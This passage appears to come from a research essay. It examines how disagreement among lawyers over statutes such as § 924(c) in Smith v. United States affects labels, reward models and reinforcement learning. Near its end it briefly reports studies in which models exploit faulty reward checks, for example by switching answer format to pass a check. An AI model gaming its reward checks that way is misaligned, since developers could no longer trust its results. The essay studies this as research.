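Agreement reached through discussion may not extend beyond the people who took part. Zanoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues, outside law, in which pairs of annotators wrote guidelines together. Agreement improved within the pairs but was much worse between members of different pairs. Each pair seems to have developed its own conventions. If pairs of lawyers did the same, a developer who measured agreement only within pairs would badly overestimate how reproducible the labels are.

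### A decision chart

Four senior law students classified paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions for *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023). They labeled reasoning "formal" if it applied rules mechanically and "grand" if it considered social and economic consequences, and they used a third label for everything else. The team measured agreement every week and discussed the paragraphs that divided the students most. Before the fifth week, they added a decision chart that broke the choice into a series of guided questions.

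Agreement rose after the chart was introduced, but the chart may not explain all of the increase. The students were also gaining practice, discussing hard examples and revising their instructions. Separating these effects would require a comparison group that had the same discussions without the chart. The final alpha was still only 0.63, which is below the usual threshold for tentative conclusions.

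A chart can raise agreement by preventing someone from skipping a step, which removes a genuine error, or by settling a debatable point through its wording or order. A chart for *Smith* might begin with the question of whether the defendant used the gun as a weapon, with every "no" leading to "not covered". Annotators would then agree almost perfectly, because the person who drew the chart had already adopted Scalia's reading. A written instruction to a language model about how to interpret a statute can have the same effect.

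The students could also mark a paragraph as "low confidence", and did so for 101 of 2,748. They marked 11% of the paragraphs labelled formal this way, but under 2% of those with no relevant reasoning, which showed where classification was hardest. The team then discussed each marked paragraph and stored the majority's choice as the training label, so a model trained on the label alone would get no information about the students' doubt.

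### What persistence can show

Disagreement that remains after lawyers get better facts and reconsider is less likely to come from a slip, provided that reconsidering corrects slips more often than it changes defensible answers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all disputes come from slips and that both answers are defensible in the other half. If private reconsideration resolves 80% of the slips and 10% of the defensible disagreements, then 10 slips and 45 defensible disagreements remain out of every 100 disputes. The share of disputes that come from slips falls from 50% to 18% of those remaining.

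Suppose instead that a senior colleague resolves 80% of both kinds. Ten slips and ten defensible disagreements remain, so slips still make up half the disputes. Agreement has risen much further than under private reconsideration, but a dispute's survival is no longer evidence of its cause. The EU arbiter may have resolved disputes in nearly this way.

This suggests collecting labels in stages. Lawyers would first receive the missing facts and a precise question, then reconsider their conflicting answers without seeing anyone else's. Only then would they discuss the answers, and the developer would keep a record of every earlier one. To test whether the discussion corrected errors or only created a local convention, the developer could give the revised instructions to lawyers who took no part in it. If their answers agree with the first group's, a local convention is a less likely explanation,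 although the instructions themselves could still be causing the agreement.

Private reconsideration would not remove a shared misunderstanding or a strong policy preference, so the 18% in the example includes only slips, not all errors. In *Smith*, it is hard to believe that the three justices on one side or the six on the other had overlooked something after full briefs and oral argument. One side could still have been wrong about what the statute means.

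## Is there a correct answer when competent lawyers disagree?

The three dissenters in *Smith* could be wrong only if § 924(c) already determined the answer when the case reached them. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, argued that laws are always incomplete, so judges in doubtful cases have to choose. If he is right, a minority vote in such a case needn't be a mistake. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, replied that a best answer almost always exists, even when lawyers can't agree on it. On that view, the developer still has to find out which side is mistaken.

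### Hart and the incomplete rule

Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by what he called a penumbra of debatable cases, such as roller skates and toy cars. If a toy car is a vehicle, the rule bans it, but logic can't show whether a toy car is a vehicle, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

The decision needn't be arbitrary. Hart thought judges should decide penumbral cases in the light of social aims, and he compared deciding them blindly to tossing a penny. But he rejected the view that those aims are part of the rule and so already contain the answer. He thought it less mysterious to say that laws are "incurably incomplete" and that judges fill them in. He also argued that if aims were part of every rule, even the clearest case would be open to reconsideration whenever someone doubted the policy.

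On this view, if trading a gun falls in the penumbra of "uses", the six justices in the majority and the three who dissented made different choices, and neither side necessarily misread the statute. The hard label "covered" would record the majority's choice.

### Fuller and the clear cases

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected that words alone don't settle even the easy cases. He imagined a statute that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger is asleep, but the statute seems to be aimed at people like the man with the blanket. Fuller doubted that a judge would be unfaithful to the law if he fined the man with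 the blanket and freed the passenger.

Fuller argued that a case is easy when it falls within the rule on any plausible account of the rule's purpose. We know that a noisy car must stay out of the park, for example, because that follows whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or pedestrians. This test is useful for annotators, who might otherwise call a case settled just because the rule's wording fits.

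Fuller's objection does less damage to Hart's account of doubtful cases. Schauer (2008) points out that Fuller was attacking the idea of a core fixed by language, and would have had little quarrel with the penumbra. A statute's purpose can also be as disputed as its wording. In *Smith*, Justice O'Connor argued that a gun brought to a drug deal as currency can become a weapon in an instant, so there is reason to apply the statute if it was meant to keep drug deals from turning violent. That reason is absent if the purpose was only to punish people who threaten or shoot someone.

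### Dworkin and the answer nobody can prove

In Dworkin's example, a statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is divided over whether that is sacrilegious. Few of the legislators had thought about that question.

Dworkin separates the vagueness of a word from the vagueness of the law. Suppose courts followed a rule that vague language changes the law only in cases it indisputably covers. Tom's contract would then be valid, because it isn't indisputably sacrilegious, even though the word "sacrilegious" would be as vague as before. Dworkin uses this rule, without recommending it, to show that a statute's effect depends on principles of interpretation as well as on its words, so a doubtful word needn't leave a gap in the law. This argument is a more serious problem for Hart than Fuller's sleepers, because it concerns the doubtful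 cases themselves. A defender of Hart can answer that lawyers disagree about the principles of interpretation too.

Dworkin therefore has to explain how a legal claim can be true when reasonable lawyers who know all the facts still reject it. He imagines scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may call a statement about David true only if Dickens wrote it or something that implies it, and false only if he ruled it out. Many questions about David then have no answer. Under looser rules, a statement is true if it fits what Dickens wrote better than its opposite does, because it better explains why David acted as he did. Most interesting questions then have an answer, although competent readers will sometimes dispute it. A few questions still have no answer, such as whether David had type-A blood.

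Dworkin thinks a legal claim is true if the best justification for the settled law supports it more strongly than its opposite. He judges a justification by its fit and its political morality. Fit is roughly how much of the settled law someone who accepted the justification would have enacted. Political morality is how close the justification comes to capturing the rights people really have. In a developed legal system with a great deal of settled law, he expects ties on fit to be "so rare as to be exotic", and the second test makes overall ties rarer still.

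Dworkin's argument is most open to objection at the second test. If two justifications fit about equally well, the answer depends on which moral theory is better. A moral sceptic will say that neither is better, and others may say that the two can't be compared, which is different from a tie. Dworkin acknowledges both possibilities and says that nobody has yet made such an argument work, but he doesn't claim to have shown that nobody could. A large body of law makes an exact tie on fit unlikely, as he says, but it doesn't give lawyers a way to measure which side is slightly ahead.

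Lawyers' confidence in their answers doesn't settle whether a correct answer exists. Mandel, in *Dworkin, Hart, and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective*, describes Dworkin's observation that lawyers often argue, and judges often reason, as if a question had a single right answer even when no statute or binding decision clearly governs it. Mandel asks whether a theorist should describe such a dispute as the participants see it or from a separate standpoint. Annotators are participants, so each will usually think one side has the better argument. A developer who counts their answers is an observer and can record a 6–3 split without deciding who was right.

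### What a majority shows about the right answer

Suppose *Smith* did have a correct answer. The 6–3 vote is evidence of what it was only if justices tend to be right in cases like this. Let each justice independently reach the correct answer with probability *q*, and suppose there is no other reason to favour either side. Three votes on each side cancel out, which leaves a majority of three, and the chance that the majority is right is

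*q*³ / [*q*³ + (1 − *q*)³].

The majority is right with probability 93% if *q* is 0.7 and 77% if *q* is 0.6. If *q* is 0.5, the vote carries no information.

Nobody can measure *q* for contested cases, because that would require a list of correct answers made independently of the votes. The justices also don't vote independently. If several of them share a method of interpretation that gives the wrong answer in this case, their votes together provide little more evidence than a single vote. A developer who treats the majority's answer as correct is therefore assuming that *q* is well above one half, and can't check that assumption.

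### Disagreement and ambiguity

Courts often start by asking whether a text is plain or ambiguous. Lawrence Solan, a lawyer and linguist, criticised this habit in *Pernicious Ambiguity in Contracts and Statutes* (2004). The two categories work badly when everyone in a dispute finds the text clear but reads it differently. In *Smith*, O'Connor and Scalia both argued that the ordinary meaning of "use" supported their side.

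Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, argues that disagreement alone doesn't make a text ambiguous, because lawyers and judges can be mistaken. He accepts the common textualist point that a text is ambiguous only if more than one reading remains viable after the reader has applied all the accepted tools of interpretation. But he treats persistent disagreement among careful readers as evidence of ambiguity. He describes a familiar pattern in which a trial court holds that a provision unambiguously means one thing, an appeals court holds that it unambiguously means another, and the highest court announces a third unambiguous meaning. The highest court may have found the best reading, but the conflicting rulings suggest that the text supported more than one serious reading.

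The usual legal test for ambiguity is whether a text has more than one *reasonable* interpretation, and Garner notes that "reasonable" is vague. Courts almost never state how much support a losing interpretation needs to count as reasonable. They also have a motive to find the text clear, because calling it ambiguous makes it harder to present the result as inevitable.

Garner also wants judges to identify the kind of uncertainty before they call a text clear or unclear, because some doubts aren't about the meaning of a word. A contract may require shipment on the *Peerless* when two ships have that name. A letter of intent may leave unclear whether the parties have bound themselves or only announced that they will keep talking. A statutory clause that lets a court award attorney's fees "notwithstanding any other provision" may override every other rule on fees, or apply only where there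 is none. A dictionary won't resolve any of these doubts, but evidence about the surrounding circumstances might show which ship was meant, and the structure of the whole statute might show how far the fee clause reaches.

Contested cases and ambiguous texts therefore overlap but are not the same. Half the lawyers on a panel could misapply the accepted tools of interpretation, making the case contested even though those tools, correctly applied, leave only one reading. Lawyers could also agree that a text is hopelessly unclear and still agree on whether the statute applies, because the law has a rule for unclear texts.

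### How courts close doubtful cases

A court must decide a case even when the law is unclear. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, for example, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. The law does leave judges free on some matters, and Dworkin gives the example of choosing a sentence within a statutory range of three to five years. But a judge deciding whether conduct is a crime has a duty to decide one way if it is and the opposite way if it isn't. Every decided case therefore produces a yes or a no, whether or not the law contained an answer beforehand, so a dataset built from judgments will make the law look more complete than it may be.

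In American criminal cases, the rule of lenity resolves doubt about a statute in the defendant's favour. It works a little like Dworkin's rule for sacrilegious contracts and has the same practical difficulty that judges can disagree about whether a case is doubtful enough for the rule to apply. In *Smith*, O'Connor and Scalia disagreed about this as well as about the word "uses". O'Connor refused to apply lenity because the mere possibility of a narrower reading didn't make the statute ambiguous. Scalia replied that the question was at least debatable and that this was enough for Smith to win.

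Deference to government agencies was another way to resolve doubtful cases. Under *Chevron* (1984), federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that the agency administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so federal judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency's view may still persuade them, and a statute may still leave some matters to an agency's discretion. The majority also asserted that every statute has a single best meaning, however impenetrable it looks. That is close to Dworkin's position, but a court ruling can't settle whether he is right.

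The change affects the use of older judgments as labels. When a court upheld an agency's reading under *Chevron*, it may have found only that the reading was reasonable. A developer who stores that reading as the best one introduces label noise, even if the court correctly applied the law of its day.

### Sources held in reserve

Courts used lenity and *Chevron* only after other sources had failed to settle the question. Samaha calls this lexical ordering and compares it to alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Courts often treat legislative history the same way. In 2018 he counted more than forty state supreme courts that did so, and about thirty-five that treated the views of state agencies this way. New York's highest court was an exception, and treated legislative history as relevant even when the words were clear.

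Samaha compares lexical ordering with two simpler methods, weighing all the sources together and excluding the weaker ones. He expects lexical ordering to produce a decisive result more often than either. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the text favours coverage by 2 points and the legislative history opposes it by 2. A judge who adds the scores has a tie, while a judge using lexical ordering stops once the text is clear enough and answers "covered". Now suppose the text is evenly balanced and the legislative history still opposes coverage. A judge who excludes legislative history has a tie, while a judge using lexical ordering can turn to it and answer "not covered".

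This method is decisive, but a judge who stops at the text may ignore useful evidence against her reading. The method also depends on each judge's idea of clarity. Samaha quotes Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2016, before he joined the Supreme Court, that there is no definitive guide to whether statutory language is clear or ambiguous. Samaha's own experiment with appellate judges suggested that some judges may let a reserved source influence them when they are supposed to ignore it.

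A tiebreaker doesn't have to depend on what the text means. *On Law's Tiebreakers* (Samaha, 2010) considers random tiebreakers and also examines courts as a tiebreaker for the rest of social life. A coin toss would end every dispute about a statute without making anyone's reading more accurate. Lenity is much better justified than a coin toss, but a defendant who wins because of it hasn't shown that his reading is the best one.

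### Four targets for a label

A developer who asks whether § 924(c) covers the gun trade could want to know at least four things: which reading is best, how a particular court would rule, what share of experts would say yes, or whether the law is settled. Whether a minority vote is noise depends on which of these the label is meant to record.

| Target | What a minority vote represents | Gun trade before the Supreme Court ruled | Gun trade after the ruling |
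|---|---|---|---|
| Best reading | An error, if there is one best reading and the majority found it | Disputed | Binding on lower courts, but still open to criticism |
| Predicted ruling of a named court | A forecast that may prove wrong | Eleventh Circuit: covered. Ninth Circuit: not covered. Supreme Court: uncertain | Covered, in any federal court |
| Share of experts who say "covered" | Part of the correct label | Unknown without a survey; the justices themselves then split 6–3 | Near 1 if the question is what courts must hold |
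| Whether the point is settled | Evidence that it isn't | Not settled nationally | Settled |

Events can prove a predicted ruling right or wrong, which is an advantage. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal realist, wrote that legal rules matter only so far as they help people predict what judges will do. Hart records that Llewellyn later called those words "unhappy" and at best a partial statement of the truth. A client deciding whether to plead guilty may want this prediction. But a good forecast will include a court's habits and biases along with the law, and it doesn't help a judge on that court, who would only be predicting her own decision. The label must also name the court, because courts can disagree, as the Eleventh and Ninth Circuits do.

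If the label is meant to be the share of experts who think the statute applies, the three dissenting votes in Smith v. United States should count. Removing them changes the label from 0.67 to 1 and introduces error. Using this target doesn't require deciding whether Hart or Dworkin was right, but it does require a defined group of experts and a precise question. After the 1993 decision, nearly every American lawyer would have agreed that courts had to treat trading a gun for drugs as "use" of the gun. The same lawyers might have remained as divided as the justices were about whether it was "use" in ordinary English.

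A developer can use the share of experts who think the statute applies to decide whether a case is "settled", by choosing a cut-off such as 95% agreement either way. Unlike the share, this label doesn't show which answer the experts favor, since a case is "settled" whether nearly all of them think the statute applies or nearly all think it doesn't.

The best reading is the hardest target to determine, even after a binding decision. In *Watson* (2007), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the Court had taken a wrong turn in *Smith* and that Scalia had been right about "use". Trial judges that year still had to treat trading a gun for drugs as using it. On Hart's account, the 1993 ruling in *Smith* made new law, so "covered" became correct then, even if it hadn't been before. On Dworkin's account, the ruling became part of the settled law that the best justification has to fit, so it could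 change the right answer even if the majority had been mistaken. Under either theory, the label needs a date. It also needs the version of the statute, because Congress amended § 924(c) in 1998 to reach people who possess a gun in furtherance of a drug crime.

If annotators are asked only "Does § 924(c) apply?", each must decide whether to report the best reading of the statute or the result that binding precedent requires. In 1992, a lawyer in California might have thought that trading a gun was plainly "using" it but answered "not covered" because Ninth Circuit precedent bound the courts there. A colleague who agreed with her about the statute but reported the best reading would have answered "covered". The developer would have recorded a disagreement even though the two lawyers agreed on what the statute meant and what the precedent required.

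## What do disputed labels do to a reward model and the model it trains?

Suppose 60% of a large group of lawyers think a provision covers a case and 40% think it doesn't. A developer who asks one lawyer at random will record "covered" with probability 0.6, while one who asks three and keeps the majority's answer will record it with probability of about 0.65. The choice of labeling method changes what the reward model predicts, and training the policy model then widens the gap between the policy model's answers and the experts' views.

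### Log loss and a 60–40 case

Many models that predict labels learn by minimising log loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. If the model predicts "covered" with probability *q*, and each label comes from one random expert, its average loss is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is (*q* − *p*)/[*q*(1 − *q*)], which is zero only at *q* = *p*, so the best prediction is the vote share. With *p* = 0.6, the average loss is 0.673 at *q* = 0.6, 0.693 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.984 at *q* = 0.9.

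This result assumes many labels for the case, or many cases that the model treats alike. If the dataset has only one lawyer's answer for the case and the model is large enough to memorise it, the model minimises the loss by predicting that answer with certainty.

Majority labels push the prediction *q* towards 1. If the whole group voted, the label would always be "covered", and the loss would keep falling as *q* approached 1. Small panels have a weaker effect because they sometimes return the minority's answer. If 60% of the group would choose "covered", a panel of three returns that label with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and a panel of five does so with probability 0.683.

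| Vote share | One expert says "covered" | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Panels are an expensive way to find the majority view in a contested case. When lawyers split 60–40, paying three instead of one and taking the majority vote lowers the chance of recording the minority's answer only from 40% to 35%.

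Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove a more general version of this for a simple statistical model in *How many labelers do you have?*. Training on every label recovers the true probabilities. Training on majority labels gives predictions that roughly match the chance of a panel majority, so they become more overconfident as the panel grows. But when the developer's assumptions about how people label are wrong, for example because some annotators are more reliable than others, classification still improves with panel size under majority labels, while training on every label gains little from the extra labels.

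The theory assumes that annotators all share one underlying rule and depart from it independently and at random. O'Connor and Scalia disagreed about the rule itself when they interpreted "uses a firearm", so the theory fits accidental errors better than it fits settled differences of interpretation.

### Training on pairs of answers

In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the size of the gap between two scores represents how likely an annotator is to prefer one answer. Let *d* be the score of an answer that concludes "covered" minus the score of one that concludes "not covered". If a random expert picks the better answer in each pair, the average loss is

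−*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*),

which is lowest when σ(*d*) = *p*, or *d* = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The best gap is 0.41 for a 60–40 split and 2.94 for a 95–5 split. If every label instead records the whole group's majority, there is no best gap. The loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, until the developer stops training or a penalty on large scores holds them back.

Real comparisons also depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the annotator was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, ranks answers by Borda count, the average chance that annotators prefer an answer to the alternatives. With only two answers, this is a majority vote.

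When lawyers rank three answers, the reward model can give its highest score to one that most of them disagree with. Suppose a language model writes one answer concluding "covered" and two concluding "not covered", one clear and one badly written. The 60% of lawyers who think the provision applies rank "covered" first, the clear "not covered" answer second and the bad one last. The other 40% rank the clear "not covered" answer first, the bad one second and "covered" last. The "covered" answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its win rates add up to 1.2. The clear "not covered" answer wins 40% of its comparisons with "covered" and all of those with the bad answer, so its win rates add up to 1.4. The reward model will therefore score the clear "not covered" answer highest, although most lawyers prefer "covered". A developer can avoid this problem by comparing answers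 of similar quality that differ mainly in their conclusion.

Comparisons also leave out how sure each lawyer is. Suppose the six lawyers in ten who choose "covered" each think there is a 55% chance that it is right, while the other four think there is a 5% chance. The average is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 5% = 35%, but the pairwise labels still favour "covered" by 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

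### From a 60–40 split to one answer every time

Now suppose the reward for an answer is the chance that a random expert agrees with it, so "covered" earns 0.6 and "not covered" earns 0.4. If the policy model answers "covered" with probability π, its average reward is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π.

This keeps rising until π = 1. A policy model that gave each answer as often as the experts did would earn 0.52, while one that always answered "covered" would earn 0.6. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy model to give the same answer every time, even if only 51% of experts favoured coverage.

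Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which softens this effect. With a standard penalty of strength β, the final odds of "covered" are the starting odds multiplied by exp[(2*p* − 1)/β]. In the 60–40 case with β = 0.1, a model that starts out answering "covered" 50% of the time ends at about 88%, and one that starts at 90% ends at about 98.5%. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers, but the final rate depends on β and the starting model as well as on how the experts split.

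If a share *p* of experts say the statute covers a case, the answer "covered" earns on average *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 more reward than "not covered". This gap is 0.2 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.9 when *p* is 0.95, so a contested case gives a weaker signal. The signal also varies more if a new random expert grades each answer with a 0 or a 1. In the 60–40 case, the difference between the grades of one "covered" answer and one "not covered" answer then has a standard deviation of 0.69, more than three times its average. A developer would need about 48 such comparisons before the average difference was twice its standard error, but only one in the 95–5 case.

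A learned reward model removes much of that variation because it normally gives the same answer the same score each time. But a common training procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can make a small difference in score count as much as a large one. It takes a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers score 0.6 and two score 0.4, the results are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two scores of 0.95 and two of 0.05 give the same results, so the contested case changes the policy model as much as the nearly settled one. In practice, scores also vary with style and citations, so the legal conclusion accounts for a smaller part of the difference.

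### Random slips, hard cases and strict lawyers

If the label is supposed to record the majority's view, a minority answer counts as noise, and its effect depends on which cases it occurs in. A lawyer who occasionally ticks the wrong box will do so in easy and hard cases alike. If 10% of labels are wrong for this reason, the right answer's average advantage over the wrong one falls from 1 to 0.8 in every case, and enough labels will make up for the errors.

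Disagreement over coverage is concentrated in hard cases. Suppose all lawyers agree on 750 cases in a dataset and split 60–40 on the other 250. If one lawyer labels each case, about 100 labels, or 10% of the total, will reflect the minority view. The error rate is 0% in the settled cases and about 40% in the contested ones, so the overall rate of 10% describes neither group. The average advantage is 1 in the settled cases and 0.2 in the contested ones. The French annotators' disagreements were similarly concentrated in the passages the filtering model had accepted.

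Consistent differences between annotators can do more damage, because the reward model may learn them as differences in the law. Suppose a strict lawyer says "covered" in 45% of contested cases and a lenient one in 65%, whatever the subject. If the developer assigns cases to them at random, the reward model will learn that about 55% of contested cases are covered in both tax and employment law. If the strict lawyer labels all the tax cases and the lenient one all the employment cases, it will learn 45% for tax and 65% for employment.

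The policy model then exaggerates the 20-point difference between the two people. If the reward model can't distinguish the contested cases within each area, the highest-reward policy is to answer "not covered" in all the contested tax cases and "covered" in all the contested employment cases. More labels under the same arrangement would only make the reward model more confident in the false difference between the two areas of law.

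The numbers in this example are realistic, since the two French annotators said yes to 50% and 67% of the same passages. Floro and colleagues could measure that difference because both annotators labelled every pair, but a developer who divides the work by subject would have no overlapping labels and could not measure it. If specialists need to label their own fields, each should also label some shared cases, and the developer should record who gave each answer.

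Those records allow a developer to adjust for individual annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. On chat preferences from 227 annotators, this raised a Llama-3-8B model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers, from 36.7 to 41.1. But a careful lawyer with an unpopular reading of a statute may look unreliable. In the hate-speech study, the annotator with the most training in criminal law agreed least with the others.

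In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators' demographic, psychological and other recorded characteristics explained little or none of their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened these people out in advance. It is still unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

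### Reward models trained on real disagreement

The main experiments on disagreement and reward models use ordinary chat, so their results are only indirect evidence about law. *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese legal model trained by reinforcement learning, warns that reward model errors could have serious consequences in law, but it does not test disputed labels. The closest legal results come from the French classifiers, which were not reward models. Their false positives were more common on disputed passages.

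In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of paired chat answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After leaving out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Answer length contributed to roughly 40% of the disputes they examined in each collection, and errors contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

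Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's choice and others on every annotator's choice. By the derivation above, a model trained on every choice should give disputed pairs a smaller score gap. They tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each collection by measuring how often a disputed pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one. A result of 1 would mean always, and guessing would give 0.5.

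| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Predicts an average score and its spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Both Bradley–Terry models were slightly worse than guessing at identifying disputed pairs. Training on every label made the model less confident, but that didn't help it identify those pairs. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, it gave the preferred answer an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 when trained on majority labels.

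The derivation holds for a model that can already identify which cases divide people. A real reward model has to infer this from the text, and a few thousand pairs may not be enough for it to learn how. The version in the last row predicts both an average score and how much scores vary between annotators. It detected disputes better than the others, though far from reliably, and predicted which answer people preferred about as accurately. Detecting disputes might be easier in law if contested provisions have recognisable wording, or harder because lawyers' labels are scarce.

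*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) similarly found that a hate-speech classifier trained on majority labels was overconfident about posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The paper treats the extension to reward models as a hypothesis because its evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when annotators follow different instructions and the reward model's input doesn't show which instructions they followed. In half of the data, annotators chose the more helpful of two chat answers, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers then gave each reward model pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

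| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model followed neither instruction consistently. A legal dataset could have the same problem if some lawyers reported the best reading of § 924(c) and others reported what binding precedent required. A model trained on those labels would mix the answers to two different questions, and its output would be hard to interpret as an answer to either one.

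A reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer reduced the problem. Judging answers by the bottom of that range lowered the rate of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version of the model, without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. This works when there is a safe answer that few annotators strongly dislike. When experts split 60–40 on whether a statute applies, either conclusion displeases a large group, so comparing the lowest scores gives little guidance.

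### What happens when the reward is wrong

Other researchers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the policy model against an automatic check instead of a learned reward model, usually on mathematics or code. Training a legal model by comparing its conclusions with stored hard labels is similar, but mathematical problems normally have an answer that experts accept, which disputed legal questions lack.

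In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether a faulty check only slows learning or changes its outcome. They define *J* as the chance that the check rewards a good answer minus the chance that it rewards a bad one. In their mathematical model, bad answers disappear if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below zero. As predicted, in experiments with Python problems, a small language model's accuracy improved when *J* was positive and declined when it was negative.

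If "good" means the majority's answer and a new random expert grades every attempt, *J* equals 2*p* − 1. The theory then predicts that the policy model will settle on the majority's answer in both a 60–40 case and a 95–5 case. By the theory's formula for late training, reducing the minority's answer to the same small share would take about ten times as many steps in the 60–40 case. If the minority had the better reading, training would remove the correct answer in the same way.

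The theory also predicts that whichever kind of good answer was most common at the start will crowd out the rest. Answers that reach "covered" through a dictionary definition could therefore replace those that rely on the statute's purpose, even if lawyers found both equally convincing. The team didn't test this on legal arguments.

### Redrawn labels and stored labels

Rad's result depends on errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but a stored label stays the same. If a developer asked only one lawyer, who said "not covered", then "covered" answers to that question will receive no reward, however long training continues. Only the labels on similar cases can move the model toward "covered".

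In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) make this criticism of earlier studies that had found training to be robust. They also found that about 16% of the answers were correct in a mathematics dataset that earlier researchers had described as entirely wrong. After they removed the correct answers, a model trained on only wrong answers scored 8.5% to 10% lower than one trained on correct answers. Even when only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%.

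Zhu and Kang's second experiment comes closer to law because it uses mistakes that people made. The task is to turn a question in ordinary English into a database query. They took 600 examples from a popular dataset and corrected 372 of them (62%). Models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than models trained on the corrected ones. But the researcher who proposed the corrections and the one who checked them disagreed only twice, and the team resolved both disagreements. Most of the mistakes were therefore probably ones that experts could recognise, unlike the dispute in *Smith*, which two careful lawyers would not resolve so easily.

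A wrong legal label may also be more harmful than a wrong mathematical one, because the question of whether a statute applies has only two possible answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong reference answer misleads a model only if the model sometimes produces that answer. A model might never produce a particular wrong number, in which case the label has no effect, but it will almost always be able to produce "not covered".

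Models also differ in how easily they learn errors in the labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Models whose rewards levelled off fastest on correct data were generally less robust to these errors. One Llama model learned the wrong mathematical answers nearly as fast as the right ones, so a rising reward during training is poor evidence that the labels are correct.

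### Can a developer correct for the noise?

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a correction for known error rates. If a check wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of good ones, they replace each reward *r* with

(*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

On average, this correction restores the reward that a perfect check would have given. One test on mathematics used a check made to reject correct answers more often when their format was unusual. Training without a correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with this correction raised it to 31.2%, and a related correction raised it to 31.9%.

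Zhu and Kang tried the related correction on data where the reference answers were wrong and found no consistent benefit. The two results are compatible because the correction assumes that errors occur at rates the developer can estimate, so it is less useful when the errors are specific to individual questions.

In a contested legal case, the correction also assumes that the majority is right, which is the point in dispute. If the developer treats the 40% minority as mistaken, both error rates are 0.4, and the formula turns a reward of 1 into 3 and a reward of 0 into −2. "Covered" then receives an average reward of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and "not covered" receives 0. These are the rewards of a unanimous case, so the correction has removed the disagreement. It has also made the individual rewards vary five times as much as before.

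### Errors a model can learn to exploit

The overall error rate can also be a poor predictor of how much label errors harm the trained model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums of decimal numbers and added different faults to the check on the models' answers. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final performance. A fault that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to use another format.

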